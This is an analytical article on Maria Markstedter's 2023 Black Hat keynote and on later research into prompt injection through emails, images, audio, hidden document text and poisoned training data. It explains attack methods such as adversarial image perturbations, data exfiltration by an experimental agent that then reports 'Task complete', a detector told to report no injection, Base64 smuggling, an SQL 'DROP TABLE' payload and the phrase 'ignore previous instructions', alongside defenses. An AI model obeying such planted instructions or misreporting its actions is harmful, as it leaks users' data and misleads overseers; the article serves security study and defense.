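# Maria Markstedter on prompt injection and multimodal models as attack surfaces

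## What Markstedter said in 2023 and how well it is recorded

Maria Markstedter founded Azeria Labs, which teaches security specialists to reverse-engineer software for Arm processors, the chips in most smartphones, and to write exploits for the flaws they find. The author's note in her textbook *Blue Fox* (2023) lists earlier work in threat intelligence and penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission), and time as chief product officer of Corellium, a startup that makes virtual Arm devices.

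On Wednesday 9 August 2023, Markstedter gave the opening keynote at Black Hat USA, an annual security conference in Las Vegas. Black Hat (2023) had advertised the talk, "Guardians of the AI Era: Navigating the Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow", as covering the challenges AI brings to the security industry and how the industry could use it. She warned more specifically that AI models were starting to take in images and sound as well as text, that businesses wanted to let such models act on their own, and that the two developments together would open new ways into a company's systems. Security specialists call all the points where an attacker can get something into a system its attack surface. Markstedter was a specialist in processors and exploits, and the AI research behind her warning was largely other people's.

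### An email that gives orders

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, receives all its input as one sequence, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and perhaps a document to summarize. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks which words the model should obey and which it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this with input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits the company Preamble with discovering the technique in May 2022. In most of the early cases, the attacker was the user, trying to get a chatbot to ignore its rules.

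Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to its staff's email, and a manager asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, looks like an invoice, but below the total is an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest payroll file and send it to an outside address. The manager doesn't see the instruction, but the model reads it with everything else. If the model complies, the assistant uses the manager's permissions to steal the file. Such an assistant is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a database. The attack is called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or an image.

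Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, six months before the keynote. They argued that connecting a model to outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, so that reading an untrusted page becomes rather like running an untrusted program. They described how an attacker's instructions could arrive in a page found by a search engine, in an email from a stranger, or in text that a user copies from a website and pastes into the chat without noticing them. When they tested the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on a web page affected the model even though a person viewing the page could not see them. They also foresaw a worm, a piece of text that makes one email assistant send copies of it to others.

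The same researchers, Greshake, Endres and colleagues, spoke at Black Hat that week. In one demonstration listed in their slides, *Compromising LLMs*, Bing's chatbot coaxes users into giving their names and then passes the name to the attacker inside a link. A variant puts the stolen information in the address of an image, which the chat window loads without a click from the user. According to the slides, the attacks had been speculative in February. Once they worked on Bing, the researchers informed Microsoft, OpenAI and Germany's federal office for information security. A slide on "Multi-Modal Injections" includes the question "Why just text?" and introduces researcher Johann Rehberger's attack on Google's Bard chatbot, which used an image.

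Their last slide is blunter than anything in the reports of Markstedter's keynote: "There is no mitigation, and there can be no mitigation." But the same slide also recommends extreme caution, even if that makes products less useful, and an earlier slide lists partial measures such as sandboxing (running a program where it can do little harm). They probably mean that there is no complete cure.

A later paper, *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), credits the general idea to Greshake and colleagues and the image and audio version to a group at Cornell Tech whose paper Markstedter cited. This division is slightly too simple, since Greshake and colleagues had already suggested hiding prompts in images and constructed an example. Either way, the idea was circulating before Markstedter spoke. She added an explanation of why businesses would expose themselves to the problem.

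### From a corporate race to an open attachment

Markstedter's argument started from the competition among Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to get language models into products. In *Black Hat USA*, a report for the trade site Channel Futures, Gately (2023) quotes her telling the audience that "corporate races are not driven by a concern for safety and security". She argued that security slows a company down. She also compared the models to "a troubled teenager" that lies and makes things up but that people trust anyway, and joked that the teenager was now in the safe hands of big companies racing for market share.

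Markstedter compared AI's insecure start to that of the first iPhone. In SC Media's *Black Hat USA keynote*, the editorial director Tom Spring quotes her recollection that on that phone "everything was running as root", which means that every program had full control of the device, so a flaw in any of them could give an attacker the same control. Businesses built on the phone anyway. *Black Hat 2023 Keynote* (Crouse, 2023), written for the news site TechRepublic, reports that she went on to describe how people who broke Apple's restrictions kept the company busy improving its defenses, and how this "sparked a wave of security". On that view, early insecurity is a phase. The comparison makes AI's insecure start believable, but it gives rather little reason to expect that security will follow. Apple could wall programs off from one another and patch its bugs, and it is not obvious what the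 equivalent would be for a model that has no firm way to distinguish instructions from quoted text.

Companies first reacted to ChatGPT by banning it, for fear that staff would paste confidential material into somebody else's system. According to Crouse, Markstedter rejected the conclusion that AI would stay out of business, because a market soon grew for machine learning as a service, where a firm rents a model and uses it with its own data and products. The reports don't mention that this brought the models closer to the data companies had feared leaking.

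Most AI models in use at the time accepted only text, but Markstedter expected multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of input, such as text, images and audio, to become dominant. Spring paraphrases her as saying that the more data sources a system draws on, the greater the risk that someone corrupts one of them and manipulates the outcome for a malicious purpose.

That sentence conflates kinds of input with sources of input. A text-only assistant that reads ten thousand websites takes one kind of input from many sources. Images are a new kind of input, but a model that processes only images from a factory's own cameras has hardly any new exposure to strangers. The danger Markstedter had in mind arises only if outsiders can supply the images.

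Spring's sentence may also suggest "poisoning", a word with two meanings that matter to defenders. Data poisoning, strictly speaking, means planting false or malicious material in the data used to train a model. GBHackers' *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) records a separate talk on this at the conference, based on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which describes ways to get malicious examples into the huge web datasets that developers use for training. Source corruption means tampering with material that a finished model looks up or receives while it works, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The tampering may insert a false figure or a hidden instruction, and inserting a hidden instruction is also indirect prompt injection. Removing the bad page or file normally ends the problem, whereas the fault in a poisoned model reaches everyone who uses it. Writers use "poisoning"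 for both, and Greshake and colleagues write of "poisoning the input data" when they mean documents that a finished model retrieves.

Spring's paraphrase fits source corruption better than training data poisoning. He describes a system that pulls from sources and an outcome that changes as a result, and Markstedter was leading up to agents that fetch live material from the public internet. A paraphrase can't settle which she meant, since developers also pull training data from many sources. But none of the reports quotes her on poisoned training data. The closest is a remark in Crouse's article that "model data is data at the end of the day" and deserves the same protection as other sensitive data, but this could just as well be about theft.

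Markstedter thought businesses did not want multimodal chatbots for their own sake. Crouse quotes her as saying, "What they really want is autonomous agents," a clever workforce that never sleeps and draws no salary. Crouse gives the example of ACT-1, a model Adept was developing to operate a browser and other software much as a person does. Agents pose a problem because their usefulness depends on how much they can access and how little anyone supervises them. Infosecurity Magazine (2023) quotes Markstedter as saying that organizations would have to give agents "access to a multitude of data and first-party applications", so she wanted them to rethink how they manage identity and access. Both that magazine and Gately report her prediction that threat models, an organization's working picture of who might attack it and how, would turn upside down.

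The agent therefore has access, and strangers can send it content. Markstedter then cited the Cornell Tech paper *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), in which Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues hid instructions in pictures and recordings with adversarial perturbations, usually small changes that an attacker computes to make a model respond as desired. An attacker could email such a file or put it on a website. Companies had spent years teaching people not to click on attachments in phishing emails, she said, and now had to worry about "the AI agent being exploited by automatically processing malicious email attachments". The comparison holds up well. Phishing needs a person to make a mistake, which training can make rarer, but an agent opens attachments as part of its job, so training people not to click doesn't prevent the attack.

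The agent's broad access reminded her of third-party applications, the outside services that companies connect to their mail and files. In Crouse's paraphrase, hackers had spent ten years working to make those connections safe. An outside application at least runs the code its maker wrote, but she compared the agent to a person who "believes anything they read on the internet" and, worse, "does anything the internet tells it to do". Her comparison is one of the best short descriptions of the problem in the coverage, and it includes both forms of source corruption, the false figure that the agent accepts and the hidden order that it carries out.

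### How far to trust the quotations

Black Hat posted a video of the hour-long keynote on YouTube, as Class Central's listing for *Guardians of the AI Era* shows. The written record consists mainly of six short press reports, so a remark missing from all six may still be in the recording.

Crouse had the best material. Her colleague Karl Greenberg attended and recorded the talk (Barracuda Networks, a security vendor, paid for his travel), and she worked from a transcript. Her article still contains errors. It misspells the company's name as "Azaria Labs" and dates a photograph of the talk to 10 August, a day late. It says the Cornell Tech attack used "a picture of an audio file", but the paper describes using pictures and audio files. It also says the instructions were inserted into code, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted them into a conversation with a chatbot. One quotation may contain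 an error that changes its meaning. Crouse quotes Markstedter as predicting that "data infiltration" will become trivial because agents have access to all of a company's data and apps. That reason makes more sense with "exfiltration", the security term for smuggling data out, and the two words are easy to confuse in transcription.

Comparing the reports gives some idea of how exact their quotations are. Crouse and Gately use identical wording for Markstedter's sentence about the industry's job of understanding the technology that is changing its systems. Another sentence appears in three versions. In Crouse's, she wants to rethink "identity and asset management" for "truly autonomous systems". Gately has "identity access management" and "true autonomous assistants", while Spring has "identity access management" and "truly autonomous systems". "Asset" is probably a mishearing of "access".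 These differences barely affect the meaning, and readers can be confident that Markstedter made a point when two or three reporters include it. The phishing attachments and the gullible person appear only in Crouse's article. There is good reason to accept them because they come from a recording, but no second report confirms the wording.

The other accounts need more care. BizTech's *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) originally misquoted her, according to an editor's note; the corrected text agrees closely with Spring's where the two overlap. The weakest account is Smith's *Bracing for the AI-Driven Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow* (2023), on the developers' site DZone. Smith paraphrases almost throughout, and at one point writes "Sergienko warns" where the speaker should be Markstedter. The warning, that an agent might download code with a back door, is probably hers, because Crouse reports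 something similar. Smith also gives a long list of recommendations for developers without making clear which come from the keynote and which are his own.

This uncertainty particularly affects Smith's sentence that AI systems will need data validation and sanitization "well beyond current practices". Sanitization means removing or neutralizing the dangerous parts of an input before a program processes it. The sentence has no attribution. Even if it faithfully paraphrases Markstedter, its call for more sanitization suggests that she did not think sanitization was hopeless.

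None of the six reports quotes Markstedter saying that images or audio cannot be sanitized, and none has her comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Her quoted remarks include neither the term "prompt injection" nor "least privilege". Least privilege is the security rule of giving a person or program only the access its task needs, and her concern about access points towards it.

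Markstedter comes closest to claiming impossibility in Crouse's article, where she says that the industry faces "new problems or challenges for which we just don't have any solutions". She was talking about jobs and arguing that AI would enlarge the security business, and her next sentence is that there is a lot of money in creating the solutions. Gately reports the same passage even more weakly, as a point about whatever problems the industry cannot yet solve. Markstedter was describing problems that lacked solutions in 2023 and that she expected people to be paid to solve, which is a much weaker claim than the verdict on Greshake and colleagues' last slide.

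Her plainest recorded statement about images and sound came a few months later, at Dynatrace Perform 2024, a software company's conference in Las Vegas. A client review from Dynatrace's event agency, on AAE Speakers' *Maria Markstedter* page, is dated 19 February 2024. She said multimodal AI would make outside data harder to handle because malicious instructions no longer had to be in the text of a website or an email: "they can be hidden in images and audio files". TechRadar's *The security implications of AI integration*, the source of the quotation, also reports her warning that such material may look harmless to a security evaluator. That warning is about how hard the instructions are to notice, and the article includes nothing from her on whether anyone could remove them.

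## Laboratory attacks through images, audio, documents and training data

The paper Markstedter cited describes a small experiment in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked two models that anyone could download. LLaVA takes text and images, and PandaGPT also takes audio. The researchers ran both models on a single graphics card. They needed open models because the attack requires a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an answer.

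The researchers first tried writing the instruction on the picture or speaking it over the recording, but this didn't work on either model. They also couldn't alter a picture so that the model's internal representation of it matched that of a written instruction. Separately trained parts of the model handle pictures and words, and no picture gave a representation close enough to the text's.

The attacks succeeded by starting with the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The attacker gives the model an ordinary picture and a likely question, such as a request to describe the picture. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the chosen text more probable. The attacker adjusts the values slightly to make it more probable, then repeats the process until the model produces the text. The same method works on an audio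 recording.

The simpler of the paper's two attacks makes the model give a fixed answer, such as a message sending the user to a malicious website. In the other, which the researchers call dialog poisoning (it doesn't involve poisoned training data), the forced answer is an instruction, in which the chatbot says it will always follow some rule. A chatbot processes the earlier conversation again before each reply, so the instruction keeps influencing later answers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concede that this isn't stealthy, because the user can read the instruction too, and suggest that paraphrasing it might help.

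The paper shows seven examples, five with images and two with audio. Two make the model produce a phishing message, and the other five steer the conversation, mostly towards harmless quirks such as talking like a pirate or mentioning Italy. The models could still discuss the altered pictures sensibly, so a user would have less reason to suspect the file. But the researchers report no success rates and call the examples initial proofs of concept.

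One of the four, Ben Nassi, described the attack's limits in a talk at Black Hat Europe later that year, *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds* (Nassi, 2023). He said that each model needed its own perturbation, that a person might see the changes and that compressing the file might break the attack. His slide listed ChatGPT and Bard as possible future targets, with question marks. When Markstedter warned about email attachments, the research behind her warning had shown that the attack was possible for someone who held the model's weights, but not that someone without that access could use it against a commercial assistant.

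### Why small changes add up

Bagdasaryan and colleagues didn't limit how much they changed a picture, so their examples don't establish that an invisible change is enough. A simple calculation shows why it could be enough.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 values in all. Suppose that each runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and that a program scores the image by multiplying every value by a weight and adding up the results. The weights are tiny, 0.001 on average, ignoring plus and minus signs. Now move every value by eight steps, or 8/255, in whichever direction raises the score. Each move adds only about 0.00003, but together they add

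150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7

If the program makes a decision when the score passes some threshold, a shift of 4.7 could easily change that decision. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.01 if the weights were all of equal size, because about half the changes would lower the score and offset the rest. A person might see little difference between the two altered pictures.

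Real models are not linear. The effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so the figure of 4.7 can't be used to predict how LLaVA or any other real model will behave, and an attacker has to recalculate after each small step. But as in a linear model, a great many changes, each too small to notice, can all shift the output in the same direction.

### A picture that changes the question

The 2023 attack needed the target model's weights. Later researchers have tried to build the picture on an open model and use it against a different one, which they call transfer. In CrossMPI, an attack from Xidian University, the altered picture is also meant to change how the model interprets the user's words. A user might ask about the color of a car, and the model would answer as if the question had been about an animal.

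A model processes its input through a series of layers, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who designed CrossMPI, looked for the layers where it combines a picture with the question asked about it. They trained a small classifier on each layer to identify the animal in a picture, then varied the question. Rewording the question made little difference in the middle layers, but asking about a plant instead of an animal cut the classifiers' accuracy by about 25% at layers 13 to 15 of one model. They concluded that the question affects how the model uses the picture in those layers. They then altered pictures so that the activity in such layers resembled what the attacker's own question and picture would have produced, and so that the model was more likely to give the attacker's answer.

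The researchers tested six open models on three collections of images. With two of the collections, the attacker wanted the model to respond as though someone had shown it a picture of a sheep or a cat and asked which animal was in it. With the third, the target was an object, a phone. The attack succeeded 99.24% of the time against the model used to build the picture, and 66.36% of the time on average against other models.

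The attack succeeded far less often than average on the newest of the six models, Qwen2.5-VL. The other five date from 2023. On Qwen2.5-VL, its success rate ranged from 12.75% to 29.41% across the three collections, and an older method did better on two of them. In one test, pictures built on three of the 2023 models worked on Qwen2.5-VL only about a tenth of the time. Pictures built on its direct predecessor, Qwen2-VL, worked about twice as often. Transfer seems to depend on how similar the two models are, so it is hard to infer much about a closed model whose design the attacker doesn't know. CrossMPI's targets included no closed models.

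Other choices also inflate the average. For each target, it uses the best source model's result, but a real attacker would have to guess which model to use. The attacker also knows the user's exact question and the original picture. That is plausible for a product that asks the same question about every uploaded photo, but much less so for an assistant that people can ask anything.

The sample sizes are puzzling too. Yang and colleagues say they drew 500 images from each collection, so every success rate should be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, but many are not. One rate, 12.75%, fits 13 successes out of 102, so they probably scored closer to a hundred images per collection. This matters for their claim about the middle layers. Targeting those layers gave 90.16% on one model, against 89.20% for the early layers, a difference of perhaps one image. The attack clearly works on these older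 models, but there's little evidence that the choice of layers is the reason.

The result on small changes is more impressive. When the researchers halved their usual limit to 8/255, the same change size used in the calculation above, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on every model in that comparison. Defenses varied widely in effectiveness, and the best kept the attack's success below 10%.

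### Instructions that need no calculation

An attacker who writes the instruction on a picture doesn't need the model's weights or a substitute model. This failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT in 2023, and it did badly again when Yang and colleagues tested it for comparison, averaging 1.58% across their six models. The attack depends on the model's ability to read. Early models were safe from it largely because they weren't good enough to follow written instructions, but newer models read well. In a demonstration in NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, a model reads a line of code printed on a T-shirt and writes the corresponding program. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park reports that the security company Trend Micro found GPT-4o could extract text from an image that looked blank to a person.

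NVIDIA's security testers then used pictures without words. They showed a model pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe, and it worked out the phrase "print hello world" and wrote a program to do that. Other picture sequences stood for commands to read or delete a file. The testers attribute this to designs such as Meta's Llama 4, which process image and text together from the start instead of first converting the image to text. That may be part of the explanation, but a model might also solve the puzzles because its developers trained it to be good at them, a possibility NVIDIA's article mentions.

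NVIDIA's demonstrations leave out the hardest part of a real indirect prompt injection, which is making the picture override the user's request. A model that solves a picture puzzle when someone shows it one is doing roughly what a user would want. NVIDIA also gives no success rates. Its examples do establish that an image can carry an instruction without words, which a filter that searches images for suspicious text could miss.

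Hiding instructions in a document is simpler. Word processors can mark text as hidden, which removes it from the page but not from the file, and software that extracts the file's contents for a model may include it. Park describes a Word file whose hidden instructions made ChatGPT run code and extract the document's contents. Someone had first turned on code execution by hand, and Park says it was off by default.

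Trend Micro carried the attack further on Pandora, its own experimental agent, which used GPT-4o and could run any code and reach the internet from inside a sandbox. The testers uploaded a document that looked like an actor's CV. The code inside it sent sensitive data to a server standing in for the attacker's, and Pandora then reported "Task complete", which was also part of the attacker's instructions. In this test "a crafted user query" set off the code, although Park presents such attacks as needing no user interaction. A victim would have to ask something suitable, or the attacker would have to find a way around that step. Trend Micro had also built Pandora without the restrictions normal in a commercial product, so the test shows how much damage an unrestricted agent can do but gives much less evidence of how often an ordinary one would do it.

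These methods therefore require quite different levels of access to the model. Visible words, hidden document text and picture puzzles require no access to the weights and can work on a closed model that can read or interpret them. An adversarial perturbation requires the weights of the target or of a model similar enough for the effect to transfer. It is harder to make and more fragile, but it leaves no legible message for a person or a text filter to find. For an attacker targeting a commercial assistant today, plain text in a file is probably the better choice.

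Attackers using sound have the same choice between an audible instruction and a calculated disturbance. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) covers stealthy audio injections against multimodal agents, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked chatbots. A voice assistant in a shared room picks up speech from people other than its owner, so an attacker may not need an email attachment.

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues studied calculated disturbances to the audio given to four models that combine sound, video and text. They compared six ways of computing the disturbance, each aimed at a different stage of the model's processing. The attacks were untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counted as a success. This is much easier than making an agent carry out a particular command, so a high error rate would be weak evidence of vulnerability to prompt injection. These errors would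 still matter where a wrong answer is itself harmful, for instance when a model monitors recordings for signs of danger.

### Planting material before training

All these attacks target a finished model, but data poisoning requires the attacker to act before or during training. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes a cheap way to poison the collections of captioned images used to train multimodal models. Such a collection is often a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Over time, some of the domain names expire. An attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses, and anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the replacements.

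Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of roughly 400 million. They showed that an attacker could insert material into the collection, but they did not train a large model on a poisoned version to test the effect.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, examined how much poisoned training data an attack needs. The researchers trained language models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. In these experiments, about 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker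 would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

Together, the two results don't show that a few dollars' worth of pictures could take over a multimodal model. The 250 documents were text, and the number could be quite different for captioned images. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behavior than quietly forwarding files when a particular logo appears. And commercial models go through a lot of further training, which might weaken the effect of the poisoned documents.

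### Where researchers stop counting

Success rates also depend on how many steps of an attack must work before researchers count it as a success. *AgentHijack* (2026) reports tests of agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The attacker places a small altered patch in an image on a web page. The patch has to survive the screenshot and make the model write the attacker's command. The agent's software then has to interpret the output as an action, and the computer has to carry it out. Across 600 cases, the highest of the paper's three measures was 84.5%, but the attack worked from end to end in 20.3%, or about 122 cases.

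The 66.36% for CrossMPI counts a model's answers in tests that had no computer to operate or file to steal, so comparing it with the 20.3% does not show that CrossMPI is three times as effective. CrossMPI also may not lose the same proportion of its successes in a full agent, since the models and tasks differ. Rates are most useful for comparisons within one experiment, such as the same attack with and without a defense. The NVIDIA and Trend Micro demonstrations have no rates and can show only that their attacks are possible.

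These figures don't measure the probability that a particular company will suffer an attack. *AgentHijack* used web pages the researchers controlled, recoverable virtual machines and synthetic files. Outside the laboratory, an attacker also has to get the agent to view the image, and the agent needs access to something worth stealing or damaging.

However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 20.3% chance of success, five attempts would have about a 68% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts probably aren't independent, because an agent that ignores an image once may well ignore it every time. But the attacker can change the image, or send it to a thousand companies and need only one agent to comply.

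## Why images and audio cannot be cleaned like a web form

Suppose a shop's website asks customers for their surname and pastes the answer into a command for its database. For a customer called Smith, the finished command is

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

and it fetches every record with that name. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. When Ms O'Brien fills in the form, the command becomes

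`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The apostrophe ends the name early. The database takes the name to be O and treats the rest as a further part of the command. "Brien" means nothing in SQL, the language of database commands, so Ms O'Brien gets an error message. An attacker would put something there that does have a meaning. On a database that accepts several commands at once, entering

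`O'; DROP TABLE customers; --`

deletes the whole customer table. The two hyphens turn whatever follows into a comment, which the database ignores.

Deleting apostrophes from the input would make the shop record some names incorrectly. *CWE-89*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of O'Reilly and warns that lists of forbidden input are full of loopholes. A parameterized query works better. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE surname = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database treats the name only as a value, so it looks for a customer whose surname is literally O'Brien, or literally the attacker's whole line. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, says the database then always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user types.

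So the best protection for a web form is to make sure that input such as a name can't become a command, rather than to clean it. Nobody then has to work out whether the name is dangerous.

### Two boxes, one stream

The software developer Simon Willison had this remedy in mind when he named prompt injection. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, followed an instruction inside a text instead of translating it. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Willison named the attack after SQL injection, because in both cases a program combines trusted and untrusted text. He hoped developers would one day be able to send a model instructions and data separately. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for them, but attacks in the data field still worked. By April 2023 he thought separating them would be extremely difficult,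 if not impossible, with existing model designs.

The boxes probably didn't help because the model still processed their contents together. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. In a standard model, the token for "delete" starts out as the same list whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Multimodal models such as LLaVA convert a picture into similar lists and add them to the sequence. The model can use position and labels to infer where something came from, but nothing forces it to treat the sources differently.

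In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by its technical director for platforms research, whom it names only as David C. He argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterized query. He writes that there is only ever the "next token" inside a model, and that it's "very possible" nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. He disagrees with Willison less than his title suggests. Both blame the mixing of instructions and data, and by 2023 Willison had also largely given up on a fix modeled on parameterized queries.

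The diagnosis hasn't changed much since. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports on a June 2026 talk by Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor. Fogel called prompt injection an unresolved problem, for much the same reason as David C.

A shop never wants a customer's surname to act as a command in its database, but a user may photograph a whiteboard and ask an assistant to do the tasks written on it. Whether words count as instructions or data depends on what the user wanted, so even a perfect label for their source wouldn't be enough to decide.

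Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the diagnosis into a theorem. Imagine looking at one list of numbers inside a model and guessing whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same lists equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same list. With a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. Trusted and untrusted text share many words, so TV is below 1 for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume that it stays below 1 deeper in the model, where the lists also reflect the surrounding text. They then argue that training alone can't guarantee that the model treats all versions of a message alike, because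 an attacker can reword it in endless ways and training covers only finitely many.

This does not prove that every such model is open to attack. The last step of the proof infers that a successful attack exists from the lack of a guarantee against one, which doesn't follow. The property in the theorem is also not quite the right one. It requires a model to make the same decisions about tools and refusals however an attacker words a given message, so a model that obeyed every hidden order in every wording would satisfy it. In the paper's own experiment, two small models refused the harmful request under all five kinds of injection. The theorem also excludes designs that keep trusted and untrusted material apart by construction.

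### No apostrophe to remove

When a web form asks for a surname, the programmer knows in advance which character causes trouble. In a picture, every pixel value is legitimate, even in an adversarial perturbation, so a filter has nothing comparable to delete. Visible words are no easier to filter, because an assistant that rejected every picture with writing in it would be useless for invoices and road signs. Audio has a similar problem, since a recording of a meeting may include "send Anna the file" simply because somebody said it.

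Much of this applies to text too. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison quotes the programmer Glyph, who observed that the older defenses work by correcting syntax, and that prompt injection involves no syntax error. The lack of a list of dangerous characters to filter is therefore mainly a problem with human language. Images and audio give an attacker more places to put that language, and perturbations can influence the model without any legible words.

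In one respect, though, pictures are easier to clean than text. Few people mind if a holiday photo loses some detail, whereas removing an apostrophe misspells Ms O'Brien's name. Recompressing or resizing the photo may disrupt a perturbation that depends on precise values. In the earlier scoring program, tiny changes to every value shifted the score by 4.7. Suppose every weight is randomly either 0.001 or -0.001, and a filter replaces each two-by-two block of values with its average. The changes within a block partly cancel out, and the expected shift falls to a quarter, or about 1.2. An attacker who knows about the filter can change all four values in a block by the same amount, in whichever direction moves the score as intended, and raise the expected shift to about 1.8.

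In this example, the filter weakens the attack even when the attacker expects filtering, but doesn't stop it. Real models may respond differently. Still, the best defense against CrossMPI stopped most of its attacks, so it is possible to defend against calculated attacks on pictures. Mild compression does little against large, legible writing, and resizing can reveal words that were invisible at full size.

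### What a checker can miss

A defender can also use text-recognition software to extract any writing from a picture and scan it for instructions. This should catch a plain command on an invoice. It can miss text that is too faint for the software to detect but that the model can still read, and it doesn't work on NVIDIA's picture puzzles, which contain no words. A transcript of a recording may likewise leave out a calculated disturbance in the sound.

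Attackers can exploit the same gap with ordinary text. *Prompt Injection 2.0* describes a request to the chatbot DeepSeek that contained a passage in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The chatbot decoded the passage into a working script that could read the user's login token. A filter checking the request for scripts would have found only a meaningless string.

A more capable checker can decode what the model decodes, but it may also follow the attacker's instructions. Willison's first post includes an example by Marco Buono in which the inspected text contains an instruction for the "injection detector" to report that no injection took place, and the detector complies. *ResumeShield* (2026), which concerns AI screening of job applications, cites this weakness as a reason not to rely on a language model as the detector.

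Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter much faster than the model it protects can't catch every harmful request. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to seal but takes a long computation to open. An attacker seals a harmful request inside the puzzle. The model has enough computing time to open it and comply, but the filter can't tell the sealed request from an innocent one.

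The result depends on cryptographic assumptions and on a purpose-built model that Ball and colleagues concede may behave in a contrived way. It rules out a fast filter that protects every possible model, but not one that protects the models people use. They studied users who ask for harmful content, although an attacker could hide an instruction in a file by the same method.

### Malware and phishing as comparisons

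*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) rejects the SQL comparison for another reason, likening these attacks, which it calls "promptware", to malware that works in stages. An injected prompt first enters the model's input, then may overcome its safety training, lodge in its memory, spread to other systems and finally steal or damage something. Of the 36 studies and incidents reviewed, at least 21 involved four or more of the paper's seven stages. The paper's co-authors include the security writer Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, one of the researchers behind the attack Markstedter cited.

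The malware comparison is useful for planning, since a company that fails to stop the first stage may still stop a later one. But Brodt and colleagues understate the reach of SQL injection when they describe it as typically confined to the database, since MITRE's examples include one that runs commands on the server's operating system. The malware comparison also does little to explain why nobody can reliably clean the input. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the single stream of tokens in a shorter Lawfare article with the same main title, and conclude that prompt injection "isn't something we can fix in current LLM technology".

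SQL injection can also be part of a prompt injection. *Prompt Injection 2.0* describes an attacker who tells a chatbot to act as a database administrator and list all active payment accounts, and the chatbot writes the SQL query itself. The paper's three authors work for Preamble, a company with a patent on defenses. A parameterized query protects against malicious values inserted into a command that a programmer has already written, so it offers no protection when the model writes the whole command.

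Markstedter's comparison with phishing attachments accounts for the role of meaning, which a comparison with SQL injection leaves out. A phishing email is well formed and works because of what it means to a reader with the authority to act on it, so no rule about characters would remove the danger. The comparison also sets a realistic expectation. Companies never eliminated phishing, but filters and training made it less likely to succeed, and sensible companies plan for some attempts to get through.

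The comparison to phishing fits written and spoken instructions better than adversarial perturbations, which may mean nothing to a person. It also understates the attacker's advantage, because anyone can download an open model and practice on it for weeks, while a phisher has no exact copy of the employee to practice on.

### Filters and ranked instructions

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model to delete injected instructions from material before the main model receives it. The filter also sees the user's request, which helps it decide what to keep. Across several benchmarks, it cut the attack success rate to near zero while keeping the main model useful. A company can also add it to a model it rents. DataFilter works on text, so it might clean the words that recognition software extracts from a picture, but not the picture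 itself.

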